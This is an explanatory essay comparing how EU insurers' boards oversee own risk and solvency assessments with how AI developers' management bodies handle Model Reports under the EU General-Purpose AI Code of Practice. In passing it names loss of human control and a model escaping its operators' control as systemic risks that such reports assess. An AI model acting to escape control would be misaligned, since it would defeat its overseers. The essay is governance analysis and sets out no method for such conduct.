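# Board responsibility for insurers' own risk assessments and for frontier AI risk reports

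## Insurers' ORSAs, AI model reports and the boards behind them

Insurers in the European Union and developers of the most advanced AI models both assess the dangers of their own business and report the results to a public authority. An insurer's specialists work out whether the company has enough capital for the risks it takes. An AI developer's specialists work out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, for example, or could escape its operators' control, and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Few directors at either kind of company could redo these calculations or tests, but the board still has some responsibility for the result. That responsibility is set by law for insurers and largely by a voluntary code for AI developers.

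### What an insurer assesses

The insurer's document is the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), required by Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2009/138/EC*, 2009). EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* reproduces the relevant provision, Article 45. EIOPA is the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU body that writes guidance for national insurance supervisors. Under Article 45, every insurer must work out how much capital it needs given its own mix of risks, risk limits and business plans. It must check that it continuously meets the legal capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions, the money it sets aside for claims. It must also assess how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement, a legally required amount of capital that it calculates with either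 a standard formula or its own internal model.

That last comparison matters because no standard formula fits every insurer. A company that mainly insures crops against hail may carry risks that the formula measures badly, and it uses the ORSA to work out by how much. The ORSA is the company's opinion of its own position and does not itself set a capital requirement. Broadly, the company states how much capital it needs, given what it insures, what it invests in and what it plans to do over the next few years, and concludes that it has that much.

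Risk managers usually write the ORSA, with help from actuaries and finance staff. EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, in force since 2016, set out four kinds of documentation: a standing policy on how the insurer conducts its ORSAs, a record of each one, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. Once the board has approved the process and the results, the insurer tells the relevant staff the conclusions. Insurers conduct an ORSA at least once a year, and again without delay if their risks change significantly. EIOPA also expects them to use the results when planning their capital, business and products.

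EIOPA is now shortening these guidelines. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, counts around 83 proposed deletions among 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA and governance. The revised versions are due to apply from 30 January 2027. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA does not intend to lower supervisory expectations. However, the Actuarial Association of Europe, whose response Hadjistyllis summarises, is concerned that insurers may follow a practice consistently only because it is in a guideline.

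### What an AI company reports

The counterpart at an AI company is the Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report, which is part of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by adhering to the Code, while other companies have to show it by other means, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers Model Reports. The chapter's chairs had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's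 enforcement is set to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The danger at issue is systemic risk, which in the AI Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every Signatory (a company that has signed the safety chapter) to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

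A Signatory first writes a Framework, a company-wide document that sets out how it assesses, accepts and mitigates these risks. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers, or measurable levels of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above what the model in question can do. It also describes which safeguards it would need at each tier and who in the company is responsible for what. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in the voice of a hypothetical developer. The example has parts on monitoring, model reports and "risk responsibility".

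In the Model Report, the company then applies the Framework to one model. Suppose it has set a tier at the point where a model gives a novice serious help in making a known pathogen. Its evaluators find that the model falls short of that point, but they may not have drawn out everything the model can do, so the company has to leave a safety margin. If the result still holds with the margin included, the company can conclude that this risk is acceptable. It must reach the same conclusion about the other risks, and about all of them together, before it goes ahead. In the report it gives its detailed justification, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, the test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and how it decided to proceed.

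The company's own staff write the Model Report. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets at most a summary. The office normally gets access by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith may submit an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A company sends updates on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

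The Framework roughly corresponds to an insurer's ORSA policy, and the Model Report to a single ORSA. An ORSA covers a whole company and is done every year, whereas a Model Report covers one product and has to be ready for its launch, which is a bad time to discover a problem. An insurer also has to put a figure on its capital needs, but Samwald and colleagues let AI companies express a risk either as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". An insurer that has slightly underestimated its risks can still pay claims out of its capital, while an AI company that has done the same has only its safety margin and safeguards to rely on.

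### One board or two

European company law has two basic board structures. An imaginary Irish insurer has a single board of nine directors. Six are non-executives, who hold no other job at the company, and three are the chief executive, the finance chief and the chief risk officer, who run it day to day. All nine vote on the ORSA. An imaginary German insurer has two boards with no members in common. Five full-time managers form the management board (*Vorstand*), and twelve other people form the supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*), which appoints and oversees the managers.

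Solvency II's term for the board in both companies is "administrative, management or supervisory body" (AMSB). The AI Code instead distinguishes between a management body's functions. The body performs an executive function when it sets strategy and runs the company day to day, and a supervisory function when it oversees the people who do so. In the Irish company, the six non-executives carry out most of the supervisory function, while in the German company it belongs to the supervisory board.

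The difference affects how much independent scrutiny approval involves. On the Irish board, the chief risk officer whose team wrote the ORSA votes on it alongside the directors who are meant to check her. In a two-tier company, if the management board approves the ORSA, everyone who approves it runs the business, and any outside check depends on the supervisory board choosing to look at it.

AI companies do not always fit the European pattern. An American developer typically has a single board on which the chief executive may be the only manager, and the heads of research and product attend by invitation and without a vote. Samwald and colleagues nevertheless use these two roles as examples of the executive function. They also let a company assign oversight to "another suitable independent body", such as a council, instead of its non-executive directors.

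### Owning, steering, challenging, approving

When people speak of a board's responsibility for an assessment, they often run together four different acts.

Owning an assessment means answering for it if it turns out wrong. An insurer's board owns the ORSA, and goes on owning it when outside consultants have done all the arithmetic. At an AI company the head of research might own the finding that a model is safe to release, because she runs the work that creates the risk. (In the Code "ownership" has a slightly different sense, that of managing the risk itself.)

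A board steers a risk assessment when it shapes the work before the results are known. An insurer's directors might tell the risk team to include a scenario in which a pandemic and a fall in bond prices happen in the same year. An AI company's directors might insist, before testing begins, that outside experts test the model with its safeguards switched off.

Challenge means questioning the specialists' conclusion, once they have reached it, in a way that could change the conclusion, its stated uncertainty or the decision that rests on it. For example, a director of a life insurer asks why the projections assume that customers will keep their policies when interest rates rise, and the actuaries run the numbers again. A director of an AI company asks whether a low score on a biology test shows that the model is incapable or that the testers gave up early, and the company delays the launch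 for another round of testing. Even a sharp question is not challenge if no possible answer could make a difference. A conclusion may also stay the same after challenge because the specialists had a good answer, so an outsider who sees only the final document learns little about how the board questioned it.

Approval is the formal decision that lets an assessment go forward. The insurer's board votes to adopt the ORSA's results. At the AI company, a safety committee or the chief executive alone signs off the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues call a report "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, but they do not specify who must give them.

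A board can do any of these without the others. The most common worry is that a board will give approval and do nothing else. Redmond and Shaughnessy (2016), in *Solvency II*, a set of introductory slides for Irish actuaries, report feedback from the Central Bank of Ireland that some boards had acted merely as a "reviewer" of the ORSA, when the supervisor wanted directors to lead the process from the top. The opposite also happens. An advisory council may question a safety finding well but have no power to stop the launch.

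### Between the specialists and the board

Directors rarely deal with the person who ran the calculation. Solvency II requires insurers to have four control functions, whose duties include advising the board and reporting to it. Three of these are more directly relevant to the ORSA than the fourth, compliance, which deals mainly with the law.

According to Redmond and Shaughnessy, an insurer's risk management function identifies and measures the company's risks, watches for new ones and advises the board. They say it also designs and tests the insurer's internal model, if there is one. The function is therefore hardly a neutral judge of that model's results.

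The actuarial function coordinates the calculation of technical provisions, checks the data and methods behind them, and compares past estimates with what the insurer paid out. At least once a year, it tells the board how reliable the figures are. Irish rules also require the head of the function to give the board an opinion on the ORSA itself, including whether its scenarios are adequate. An Irish director who doubts the risk team's scenarios therefore has a second specialist to ask. The head of the function must be an employee at insurers that the Central Bank of Ireland classes as high impact, but other insurers may hire someone from outside.

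Internal audit is independent of the daily business and examines whether the other controls work. Auditors should not audit their own recent work, and they check whether the company has acted on the board's decisions about earlier findings. An internal auditor can tell directors whether the company followed its procedure for testing a model, but judging whether the procedure was a good one often requires different training.

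The Code has rough equivalents for two of these. One senior executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the risk work, and someone such as a head of internal audit gives assurance to the directors. The Code has no counterpart to the actuary, a member of an established profession who owes the board a regular opinion on the numbers. The closest role is the independent external evaluator, a tester with no financial or managerial ties to the company. If the evaluator writes a report, it goes into the Model Report, confidentiality permitting.

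### What the rules ask, and whether directors can do it

The first question is what the rules require of directors. The second is whether directors can meet those requirements, in particular the requirement to challenge specialists who know far more than they do. The directive, the guidelines and the Code answer most of the first question, though their wording leaves gaps. The second needs other kinds of evidence, each of which has a limitation.

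Theory can identify the conditions under which a layperson can test an expert's claim at all, but finding out how often real boardrooms meet those conditions requires observation. In an experiment, the researcher can isolate a cause by controlling what each participant sees, though the participants are seldom directors with a company at stake. Statistical studies follow real boards and their outcomes. However, companies choose their directors, so an insurer that appoints risk experts may already have been careful before they joined.

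Supervisors can read board papers and minutes at many insurers, which academics can almost never do, but they are looking for faults and what they publish tends to be general. Public inquiries have documents and witnesses, and come closest to showing what directors asked and what they were told. However, they are held only after something has gone badly wrong, so they reveal little about boards whose questions prevented a disaster. The record of what AI companies' boards have done with safety findings is the most directly relevant to the Code, but it covers only a few years and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

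## What Solvency II requires of an insurer's board

The rules for an insurer's board come in three layers. The Solvency II directive ranks highest, and each member state turns it into national law. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/35 adds detail and applies to insurers directly. EIOPA's guidelines rank lowest, and they interpret the law but are not legally binding. The directive makes the board answerable for the insurer's compliance, but its article on the ORSA does not require the board to challenge or approve anything. Those two duties come almost entirely from the guidelines.

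### The directive

Under Article 40, the board has ultimate responsibility for the insurer's compliance with the rules that implement Solvency II. The article lists no tasks, but it is the legal basis for the board's responsibility for the ORSA.

Article 45 requires the insurer, as a company, to conduct the ORSA, show that its methods are sound and tell the supervisor the results. The insurer must also treat the ORSA as an integral part of its business strategy and take it into account in its strategic decisions. Since boards normally decide strategy, an insurer could hardly comply if its directors had never read the ORSA. But the article does not require directors to question the actuaries or vote on their findings. Article 40 makes the board responsible for seeing that the company does the ORSA properly, and the directive lets the board decide how.

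The directive does explicitly require board approval elsewhere. Article 41 requires insurers to have written policies on risk management, internal control, internal audit and, where relevant, outsourcing. The board must approve these policies in advance, and the insurer must review them at least once a year.

Article 116 applies to insurers that want to calculate their Solvency Capital Requirement with an internal model instead of the standard formula. They need the supervisor's permission, and the board must approve the application before the company submits it. The board must also approve applications for any later major changes to the model, and it is responsible for systems that keep the model working properly. Under the "use test" in Article 120, an insurer must show that it uses the model widely in running the business, including in its ORSA. An insurer that used its model only to calculate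 the capital requirement would fail this test. The same article makes the board responsible for ensuring that the model's design and operation remain appropriate and that the model still reflects the company's risks.

So the directive makes the directors of an insurer with an internal model expressly responsible for a technical matter, the fit between the model and the business. It gives directors of an insurer that uses the standard formula no responsibility as specific. They have the general responsibility in Article 40, although the insurer must assess in its ORSA whether the formula fits the company.

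### The Delegated Regulation

The Delegated Regulation covers the ORSA's content in more detail than the board's part in it. Under Article 262, an insurer's estimate of its capital needs must be forward-looking and include risks it could face if its strategy or the economy changed. Article 306 requires the report to the supervisor to include the assessment's results and conclusions, its methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the insurer's own estimate of its capital needs, the legal requirement and the capital it has. The insurer must send this report within two weeks of concluding the assessment.

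The Regulation does mention board approval in its rules on public disclosure. Article 294, in its original form, requires every insurer to state in its public solvency report how often the board reviews and approves the ORSA. This addresses approval indirectly, since insurers must disclose a practice that no article on the ORSA requires.

The Regulation also covers companies that have both a management board and a supervisory board. National law may specify that either or both count as the board. If it specifies neither, the management board counts, so the managers would be challenging their own ORSA.

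### Guidelines that work by comply-or-explain

EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) contains the ORSA guidelines and EIOPA's explanation of them. EIOPA addressed the guidelines to national supervisors. Under the comply-or-explain procedure, supervisors had two months to confirm whether they complied or intended to comply, and to give reasons if they did not. EIOPA publishes any supervisor's non-compliance. Supervisors and financial institutions must "make every effort to comply", and supervisors that comply should build the guidelines into their own frameworks.

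An insurer's national supervisor therefore usually expects it to follow the guidelines. If a board disregarded them, that alone would not put the company in breach of Article 45, but the board would have to persuade the supervisor that the company was complying with the law in some other way.

Some respondents to the 2014 consultation objected that EU law did not prescribe the documentation and stress tests in the draft. EIOPA conceded that not every requirement for the ORSA follows from Article 45 or the Delegated Regulation, but replied that some emerge only from reading the rules as a whole. For example, an insurer cannot plan for the future without analysing scenarios, and it must include some very bad ones to be properly prepared. One can defend the guidelines on the board in the same way, because directors who are ultimately responsible for an assessment need some way to find out whether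 it is any good.

Guideline 2, headed "top-down approach", is the main source of the board's duties. The board should take an active part in the ORSA, including steering how the company performs it and challenging the results. In the introduction to the guidelines, EIOPA calls this role "vital". It also wants the board to be aware of every material risk, including those that can't be quantified and those that the Solvency Capital Requirement leaves out.

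Under Guideline 4, the board should approve the policy for the ORSA. The policy describes the company's procedures and the link between its risks, its risk limits and its capital needs. It also sets out how often the company runs stress tests, what standard its data must meet, when it performs the ORSA and what would trigger an extra one. The stress tests include reverse stress tests, which start from the failure of the business and work back to what could cause it. This guideline has the strongest legal basis of those on the board. Article 41 already requires a written risk management policy approved by the board, and EIOPA reasons that this policy must cover the ORSA because the ORSA is part of risk management.

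Board approval of the results has a weaker basis. It appears in Guideline 6, which is mainly about communication. Under that guideline, the insurer should tell all relevant staff the results and conclusions "once the process and the results have been approved" by the board. EIOPA evidently assumed that boards would approve the ORSA, both here and in Guideline 19, on insurance groups. A group may ask to file one ORSA document for several companies, but it must then describe how the subsidiaries' boards take part in the assessment and in approving the outcome, so the parent company's board cannot do this alone for the whole group.

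In Guideline 13, EIOPA expects insurers to use the ORSA, and what they learned while producing it, when they plan their capital, business and products. This makes a duty already in Article 45 more specific. Article 45 does not contain a similar duty for the board to challenge the ORSA. Among the ORSA-specific rules, only Guideline 2 expressly calls for the board to do so.

### What active involvement means

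According to EIOPA's explanatory text, the board challenges how the company has identified and assessed its risks, and which factors it has considered. The board also instructs management on what to do if certain risks materialise. For instance, directors might decide in advance that the company will stop selling a product if claims on it pass a certain level.

The board also challenges the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement to make sure they suit the company. This applies to insurers that use the standard formula too, so the guidelines partly fill the gap the directive leaves.

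The board then approves the short-term and long-term capital plans. EIOPA expects these plans to include alternatives so that the company can meet its capital requirements even if conditions are unexpectedly bad. The information directors receive must be detailed enough to use in strategic decisions. EIOPA also states that producing a report or filling in templates is not enough to comply.

Under Guideline 5, the insurer should document each ORSA. A qualified third party should be able to evaluate the assessment from this record. The explanatory text's list of contents includes the assumptions and the reasons for them, the stress tests, how the company dealt with uncertain data, the resulting action plans, and how the board challenged the ORSA. A supervisor can therefore ask to see what the directors questioned, as well as that they voted. Minutes can make a short discussion look thorough,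 however, and the supervisory reviews and inquiries discussed later examine how well boards perform in practice.

Insurers can largely choose their own method for the ORSA. EIOPA accepts anything from simple stress tests to elaborate economic models, and parts of the assessment may rest on judgement if the insurer can show its reasoning. This makes the board's job harder in one respect, because directors have no prescribed calculation to check the ORSA against and have to ask whether the chosen method suits the business.

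### What directors have to know

Article 42 of the directive requires the people who effectively run an insurer, or hold other key functions, to be "fit" and "proper". Their qualifications, knowledge and experience must be adequate for sound and prudent management (fit), and they must be of good repute and integrity (proper). The insurer must notify the supervisor when these people change and provide the information needed to assess the new ones.

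For the board, the Delegated Regulation turns fitness into a partly collective requirement. Each director must be able to perform the tasks assigned to him or her, and the directors together must have the skills and experience to manage and oversee the company professionally. EIOPA's separate guidelines on the system of governance name five subjects that the board should cover between its members:

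- insurance and financial markets
- business strategy and business model
- the system of governance
- financial and actuarial analysis
- the regulatory framework

Financial and actuarial analysis is the subject closest to the ORSA. EIOPA explains this as the ability to interpret the company's financial and actuarial information, identify the key issues, and put controls in place or take other measures in response. This is much less demanding than producing the information. For example, a former finance director who has never built a mortality table could meet the standard if she can see that the company's profit forecast depends heavily on a mortality table.

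EIOPA does not expect every director to be expert in every subject. A board of nine could satisfy the guideline with two members who are strong in actuarial analysis, and conceivably with one. The rules do not specify what the other directors should do when those two disagree, or when the only director with actuarial training is also the executive whose department wrote the ORSA. A board can therefore meet the requirement for collective fitness even when the relevant knowledge is held by the people it is supposed to challenge.

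The standard is somewhat higher for insurers that use an internal model. Under the Delegated Regulation, the people who effectively run the insurer must be able to demonstrate an overall understanding of the model if the supervisor asks, though they don't need to know how to rebuild it. They must understand its structure, its general method, its limitations and the risks it leaves out.

### One ORSA from the board's side

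Suppose the imaginary Irish insurer with nine directors sells home insurance and plans to expand along the coast. It has €260 million of own funds, which is the capital available to absorb losses, and its Solvency Capital Requirement is €180 million. Under the board's risk limit, own funds should be at least 130% of the requirement, or €234 million, even after a bad year.

In January the directors review the ORSA policy. They keep the annual timetable but add a requirement that the risk team begin a new ORSA at once if the company agrees to buy another insurer.

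In February the risk team proposes three scenarios: a severe storm, a fall in share prices and a sharp rise in building costs. A non-executive who used to run a construction firm points out that a big storm itself raises building costs, because it keeps every roofer in the region busy. The board then steers the assessment in two ways. It tells the team to model the storm and the higher costs together, and it asks the team to include the coastal homes that the company expects to insure by the end of its three-year business plan, because EIOPA wants the assessment to cover at least the planning period.

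The actuarial function then advises whether the company will continue to meet the rules on technical provisions and what could make its estimates of those provisions wrong. The risk team compares the company's risks with the assumptions behind the standard formula. Under Guideline 12, it may start with a qualitative analysis and stop there if the difference is clearly insignificant. Because the company insures so many houses on one stretch of coast, the team decides to quantify the difference.

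The board receives the draft in June. In the combined scenario, the company loses €70 million after payments from its reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Own funds fall to €190 million, about 106% of the requirement. That is legal but far below the board's own limit of €234 million. To absorb the loss and stay at that limit, the company would need €304 million today, €44 million more than it has. The draft still concludes that the company has enough capital, because after such a storm it would raise €45 million by issuing debt that counts as own funds.

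One director asks who would lend to a home insurer a month after a storm that had also hit its competitors. EIOPA expects an insurer that relies on future actions such as issuing debt to examine their financial effect, what has to be true for them to work, and how it would carry them out under financial stress. The risk team checks and finds that it had assumed normal markets. It removes the debt issue from the calculation and withdraws its conclusion that the company has enough capital.

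The team returns in July with an alternative. Additional reinsurance would cost €5 million a year and reduce the storm loss from €70 million to €20 million. Own funds after the storm would then be €235 million. That is only €1 million above the limit, ignoring any effect of the reinsurance on the capital requirement, so the directors ask how reliable the loss estimate is. The actuaries reply that it could easily be wrong by more than €1 million. The board buys the reinsurance and caps the number of new coastal policies until the next ORSA.

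The board then approves the results and the capital plan, including a fallback in case reinsurance becomes too expensive to renew. The minutes record the question about borrowing, the assumption that the team withdrew and the two decisions that followed. Underwriters learn about the cap, product managers revise their sales targets, and the supervisor receives its report within two weeks. If the insurer's largest reinsurer failed in October, the insurer would have to repeat the assessment without waiting for the new year.

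A less curious board could have approved the June draft at its first meeting. The company would still have had a policy, an internal report and a report for the supervisor, but it would have had no substantial entry on the board's challenge, and it would have been relying on a loan that it probably could not get.

### Changes from 30 January 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 amends Solvency II. Member states must put it into national law by 29 January 2027, and the new rules apply from 30 January 2027. *Solvency II Reform* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the general direction as a move from a largely uniform system towards one that takes more account of an insurer's size and complexity.

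Small insurers gain the most from the amended directive. Dillon Eustace explain that companies meeting certain quantitative criteria will automatically count as "small and non-complex undertakings", with lighter requirements in areas including governance and the ORSA. An insurer with a simple business model that misses the criteria can ask its supervisor for permission to use the simplified rules. The main relief for the ORSA is that a small insurer may conduct one every two years rather than annually, unless its supervisor wants it more often. It must still conduct a new assessment without delay if its risks change significantly, and its board remains ultimately responsible under Article 40.

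Larger insurers with material exposure to climate change will have to examine at least two long-term climate scenarios. Some larger insurers will also have to include macroprudential analysis, which considers how the insurer and the wider financial system could affect each other. *EIOPA consultations and the Solvency II review* (2024), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, lists a draft standard on which insurers should have to do this analysis. Directors of these companies will have to question projections that extend further into the future and further beyond the company than most of what they see now.

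Smaller changes affect what boards approve and who may sit on them. An insurer that wants a lower capital charge on qualifying long-term share investments will need a board-approved long-term investment strategy, according to William Fry. The amended directive also sets a ten-year period for the criminal and other offences that bear on a person's good repute. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) notes that EIOPA's governance guidelines still leave this period to national law.

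In April 2026, EIOPA proposed shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including those and the ORSA guidelines. EIOPA (2026) aimed to cut their length by at least 25% where possible, and reported that it had already streamlined nine other sets, most of them by more than 25%. It considered adding new guidelines but found no major gaps that needed immediate attention. Dillon Eustace note that national supervisors will update their own frameworks once the revised versions are final.

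It remains unclear whether EIOPA will delete Guidelines 2, 4 and 6. The published replies and law-firm summaries do not identify the ORSA guidelines that EIOPA wants to delete, and EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) lists the April proposal but no final text. Without Guideline 4, the board would still have to approve the ORSA policy under EIOPA's reading of Article 41. Without Guideline 6, approval of the results would rest on disclosure rules and habit. Deleting Guideline 2 would matter most, because it would remove the explicit expectation that directors steer the ORSA and challenge its results. EIOPA's governance guidelines contain a general expectation that boards challenge the information they receive, but EIOPA is shortening those too.

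Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, argues in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that deleting a guideline does not in itself reduce the burden on insurers if the underlying legal requirement stays in force and supervisors keep asking for the same evidence. It sees more risk in deleting guidance on the ground that the process is already well known, because smaller insurers and new entrants may still depend on that guidance. It also asks EIOPA to keep it clear how the ORSA feeds into strategic decisions.

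The Actuarial Association of Europe is also concerned that supervisors' own settled practices could erode once the text has gone, as staff change and memories fade. It applies this argument in detail to the rules on own funds but does not comment on the ORSA guidelines, so it cannot be cited as opposing any particular deletion there. But the argument applies unusually well to board challenge. A new generation of supervisors could still find in Article 41 the reason directors had to approve a policy, but they would have to work out from Article 40's single sentence why their predecessors asked for a record of the board's challenge.

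## What the EU Code of Practice asks of an AI company's management body

Commitment 8 of the Code, on allocating responsibility for systemic risk, is the counterpart to EIOPA's guidelines on the board. A Signatory commits to defining who is responsible for what (Measure 8.1), giving those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2), and promoting a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). The directors who oversee management, or an independent body in their place, must have some role in this, but Commitment 8 does not require them to read or approve a Model Report.

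### Who is responsible for what

Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

- Oversight means overseeing the company's processes and measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, running those processes and managing the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping with the processes and keeping track of how well they work.
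- Assurance means telling the directors who oversee management, or another independent body, whether the processes and measures are adequate.

A Signatory must divide these responsibilities among five levels. The highest is the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body. The other four are the management body in its executive function, the operational teams and, if the company has them, internal assurance providers (such as internal auditors) and external assurance providers (such as outside audit firms). Samwald and colleagues let each company match responsibilities to levels to suit its structure and complexity.

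The scheme resembles the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which earlier drafts of the Code cited. In that model, the managers who run a business also manage its risks, a separate risk function supports and monitors them, and internal audit gives the board an independent view of both.

Oversight and assurance both concern the company's processes and measures rather than its conclusions. For example, a committee has overseen the process if it checks that the biology tests ran on schedule, that the evaluators had enough staff and that someone followed up every anomaly. It can also ask whether the evaluators were right about the model, but Measure 8.1 does not require it to.

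### A standard arrangement for larger companies

Companies can design their own allocation of responsibilities or use the one in Measure 8.1. If a Signatory meets all four conditions of that allocation, as appropriate for the risks of its models, the AI Office should presume that it has fulfilled the Measure.

The Code assigns oversight to a specific committee of the supervisory directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more independent bodies. Its glossary defines "independent external", the term for outside evaluators, but does not define an independent body. A council of outside scientists would presumably qualify, even if it had no power to delay a launch.

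The Code assigns ownership of each risk to executives who also run the part of the business that creates it, such as the head of research or product. They assign narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular research areas or products. This has the advantage that the person who can change the model also has to manage its risks, but the drawback that this person usually wants to launch it.

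For this reason, at least one executive with no responsibility for research, product development or similar business must support and monitor the work. This could be a chief risk officer or a vice president for the Framework, whose job includes conducting the risk assessments. However, Commitment 8 does not specify whom the risk officer reports to, so if the chief executive overruled her on a launch, the supervisory directors might not hear of it.

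Responsibility for assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, or to a sub-committee, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, by outside assurance. This is the only reporting line in Commitment 8 that must reach the supervisory directors or the body that replaces them. It has no timetable, so the auditor's report on how the company tests its models could arrive months after a model went on sale.

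A company that departs from the standard arrangement can still meet its commitment, but it is no longer presumed to have done so and has to show in some other way that it has clearly defined responsibilities at every level.

### The lighter version

Small and medium enterprises, and the somewhat larger companies that the EU classes as small mid-caps, can use a simpler arrangement. In a start-up with 60 employees and a board of four, for example, a single non-executive director can take the main responsibility for oversight, so the board does not need a committee.

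At least one executive must still support and monitor the risk work. The sentence on smaller companies does not repeat the ban on also running research or product development, so it is unclear whether the ban applies to them. Applying it would be awkward for a start-up whose only executive with a technical background is the head of research.

The start-up also doesn't need an internal audit function. Instead, its supervisory directors periodically assess the company's risk processes themselves, for example by approving its assessment of its own Framework. This example, which applies only to smaller companies, is the only mention of directors approving anything in Commitment 8. It concerns a review of the company's general procedures and does not mention approval of a Model Report.

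Smaller companies may also put less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. A director of the start-up may therefore have more to check, and less written material to work from, than a director of a large developer.

### Staff, money, information and computing power

Under Measure 8.2, a Signatory's management bodies must oversee how the company allocates resources to the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate for the risks. They include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

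Computing power is on the list because good tests can use a lot of it. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may have to run it thousands of times with different tools and instructions. If the product team needs the same chips to train the next model, someone has to decide who gets them, and the management body is supposed to oversee that decision. A director needs little technical knowledge to ask how much computing time the evaluators requested and how much they got.

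Unlike the text on oversight, Measure 8.2 does not mention an independent body as an alternative to the management body. But it does not specify which function of the management body should do the overseeing, so a company could argue that oversight by its executives is enough.

Those who oversee systemic risk also have a responsibility under Measure 8.1, so they should receive appropriate information and knowledge. A committee could use this to demand the full test results. But the Measure sets no minimum, such as a right to see the Model Report, so a short slide presentation could easily count as "appropriate".

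### Challenge as a sign of good culture

Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture. Leaders explain the Framework to staff. Anonymous surveys show that employees are comfortable raising concerns. Employees use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks are independent enough to assess them without bias. The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy each year and does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

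The remaining indicator is "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". This is the only reference to challenge in Commitment 8, and it is much weaker than EIOPA's expectation that an insurer's board challenge the results of the ORSA. It does not specify who should challenge decisions, so the challengers could be junior engineers rather than directors. It also does not clearly cover the test results and estimates behind those decisions. And because a company only has to allow challenge, it could still cite its surveys and whistleblower policy as evidence of a healthy culture even if no one ever questioned a launch.

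### What "confirmed" means

The Code's glossary defines a Framework or Model Report, or an update to either, as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

The Code treats confirmed Model Reports in the same way even when developers' internal approval rules differ. For example, one developer may require a signature from the chief executive, while another requires a recommendation from the chief risk officer, a review by the risk committee and a vote of the full board.

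Confirmation matters mostly for deadlines. A company must have a confirmed Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the legal criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation. The same deadline applies to confirmed updates of a Model Report. Commitment 7, which covers Model Reports, sets a deadline for giving the AI Office access to the first version, but not for confirming it.

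This gives a company's own rules some indirect force. If those rules require a board vote on the Framework, the Framework is not confirmed before the board votes, and a late vote means the company misses the Code's deadline. A company without such a rule cannot miss the deadline this way, which is a small reason not to adopt one.

The AI Office can at least find out what a company's rules are. A company must describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk and how it determines that an updated Framework is confirmed. It must also record every change in a changelog, with reasons. If a company's Framework required a board vote and the company later removed that requirement, the AI Office would see the change and the company's explanation.

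### One Model Report, from evaluation to the AI Office

Suppose an American developer has a board of seven, on which the chief executive is the only manager. Three of the other directors form a risk committee. The company is preparing to launch a model that is better at biology than its predecessors, and it already has a Framework. The chief executive approved the Framework alone, as the company's rules allow, though the board could have reserved that decision for itself.

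While the model is in training, the evaluators run quick automated tests at points set in advance in the Framework. The biology scores have risen faster than expected, so the evaluators begin a deeper assessment. The risk committee may ask for a warning whenever this happens, but no one has to send one.

The risk team then identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for them. In one scenario, a novice uses the model to work out why his attempts to grow a pathogen keep failing. A director who used to run a laboratory could suggest another, in which an experienced but careless researcher uses the model to save time. The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but it does not require the company to show them to directors.

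The full evaluations come next. The company has set its tier at 60 out of 100 on a troubleshooting test, and the model scores 48. Here too, the directors have no required role beyond the management body's oversight of resources, which they could use to check whether the evaluators had enough time.

The team now adds a safety margin of 10 points to decide whether the risk is acceptable. This gives 58, which is still below the tier, so the team concludes that the risk is acceptable.

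At this stage, a director on the committee might ask how much the previous model's score rose once outside researchers had worked on it. The answer matters because Measure 4.1 requires the margin to take account of potential limitations in the assessment, and gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example. If the score rose 14 points, the same allowance would put the new model at 62, above the tier. The team would then have to rethink its margin and perhaps its conclusion. If the company could no longer find the risk acceptable, it would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. But the company can complete this step without any director asking the question.

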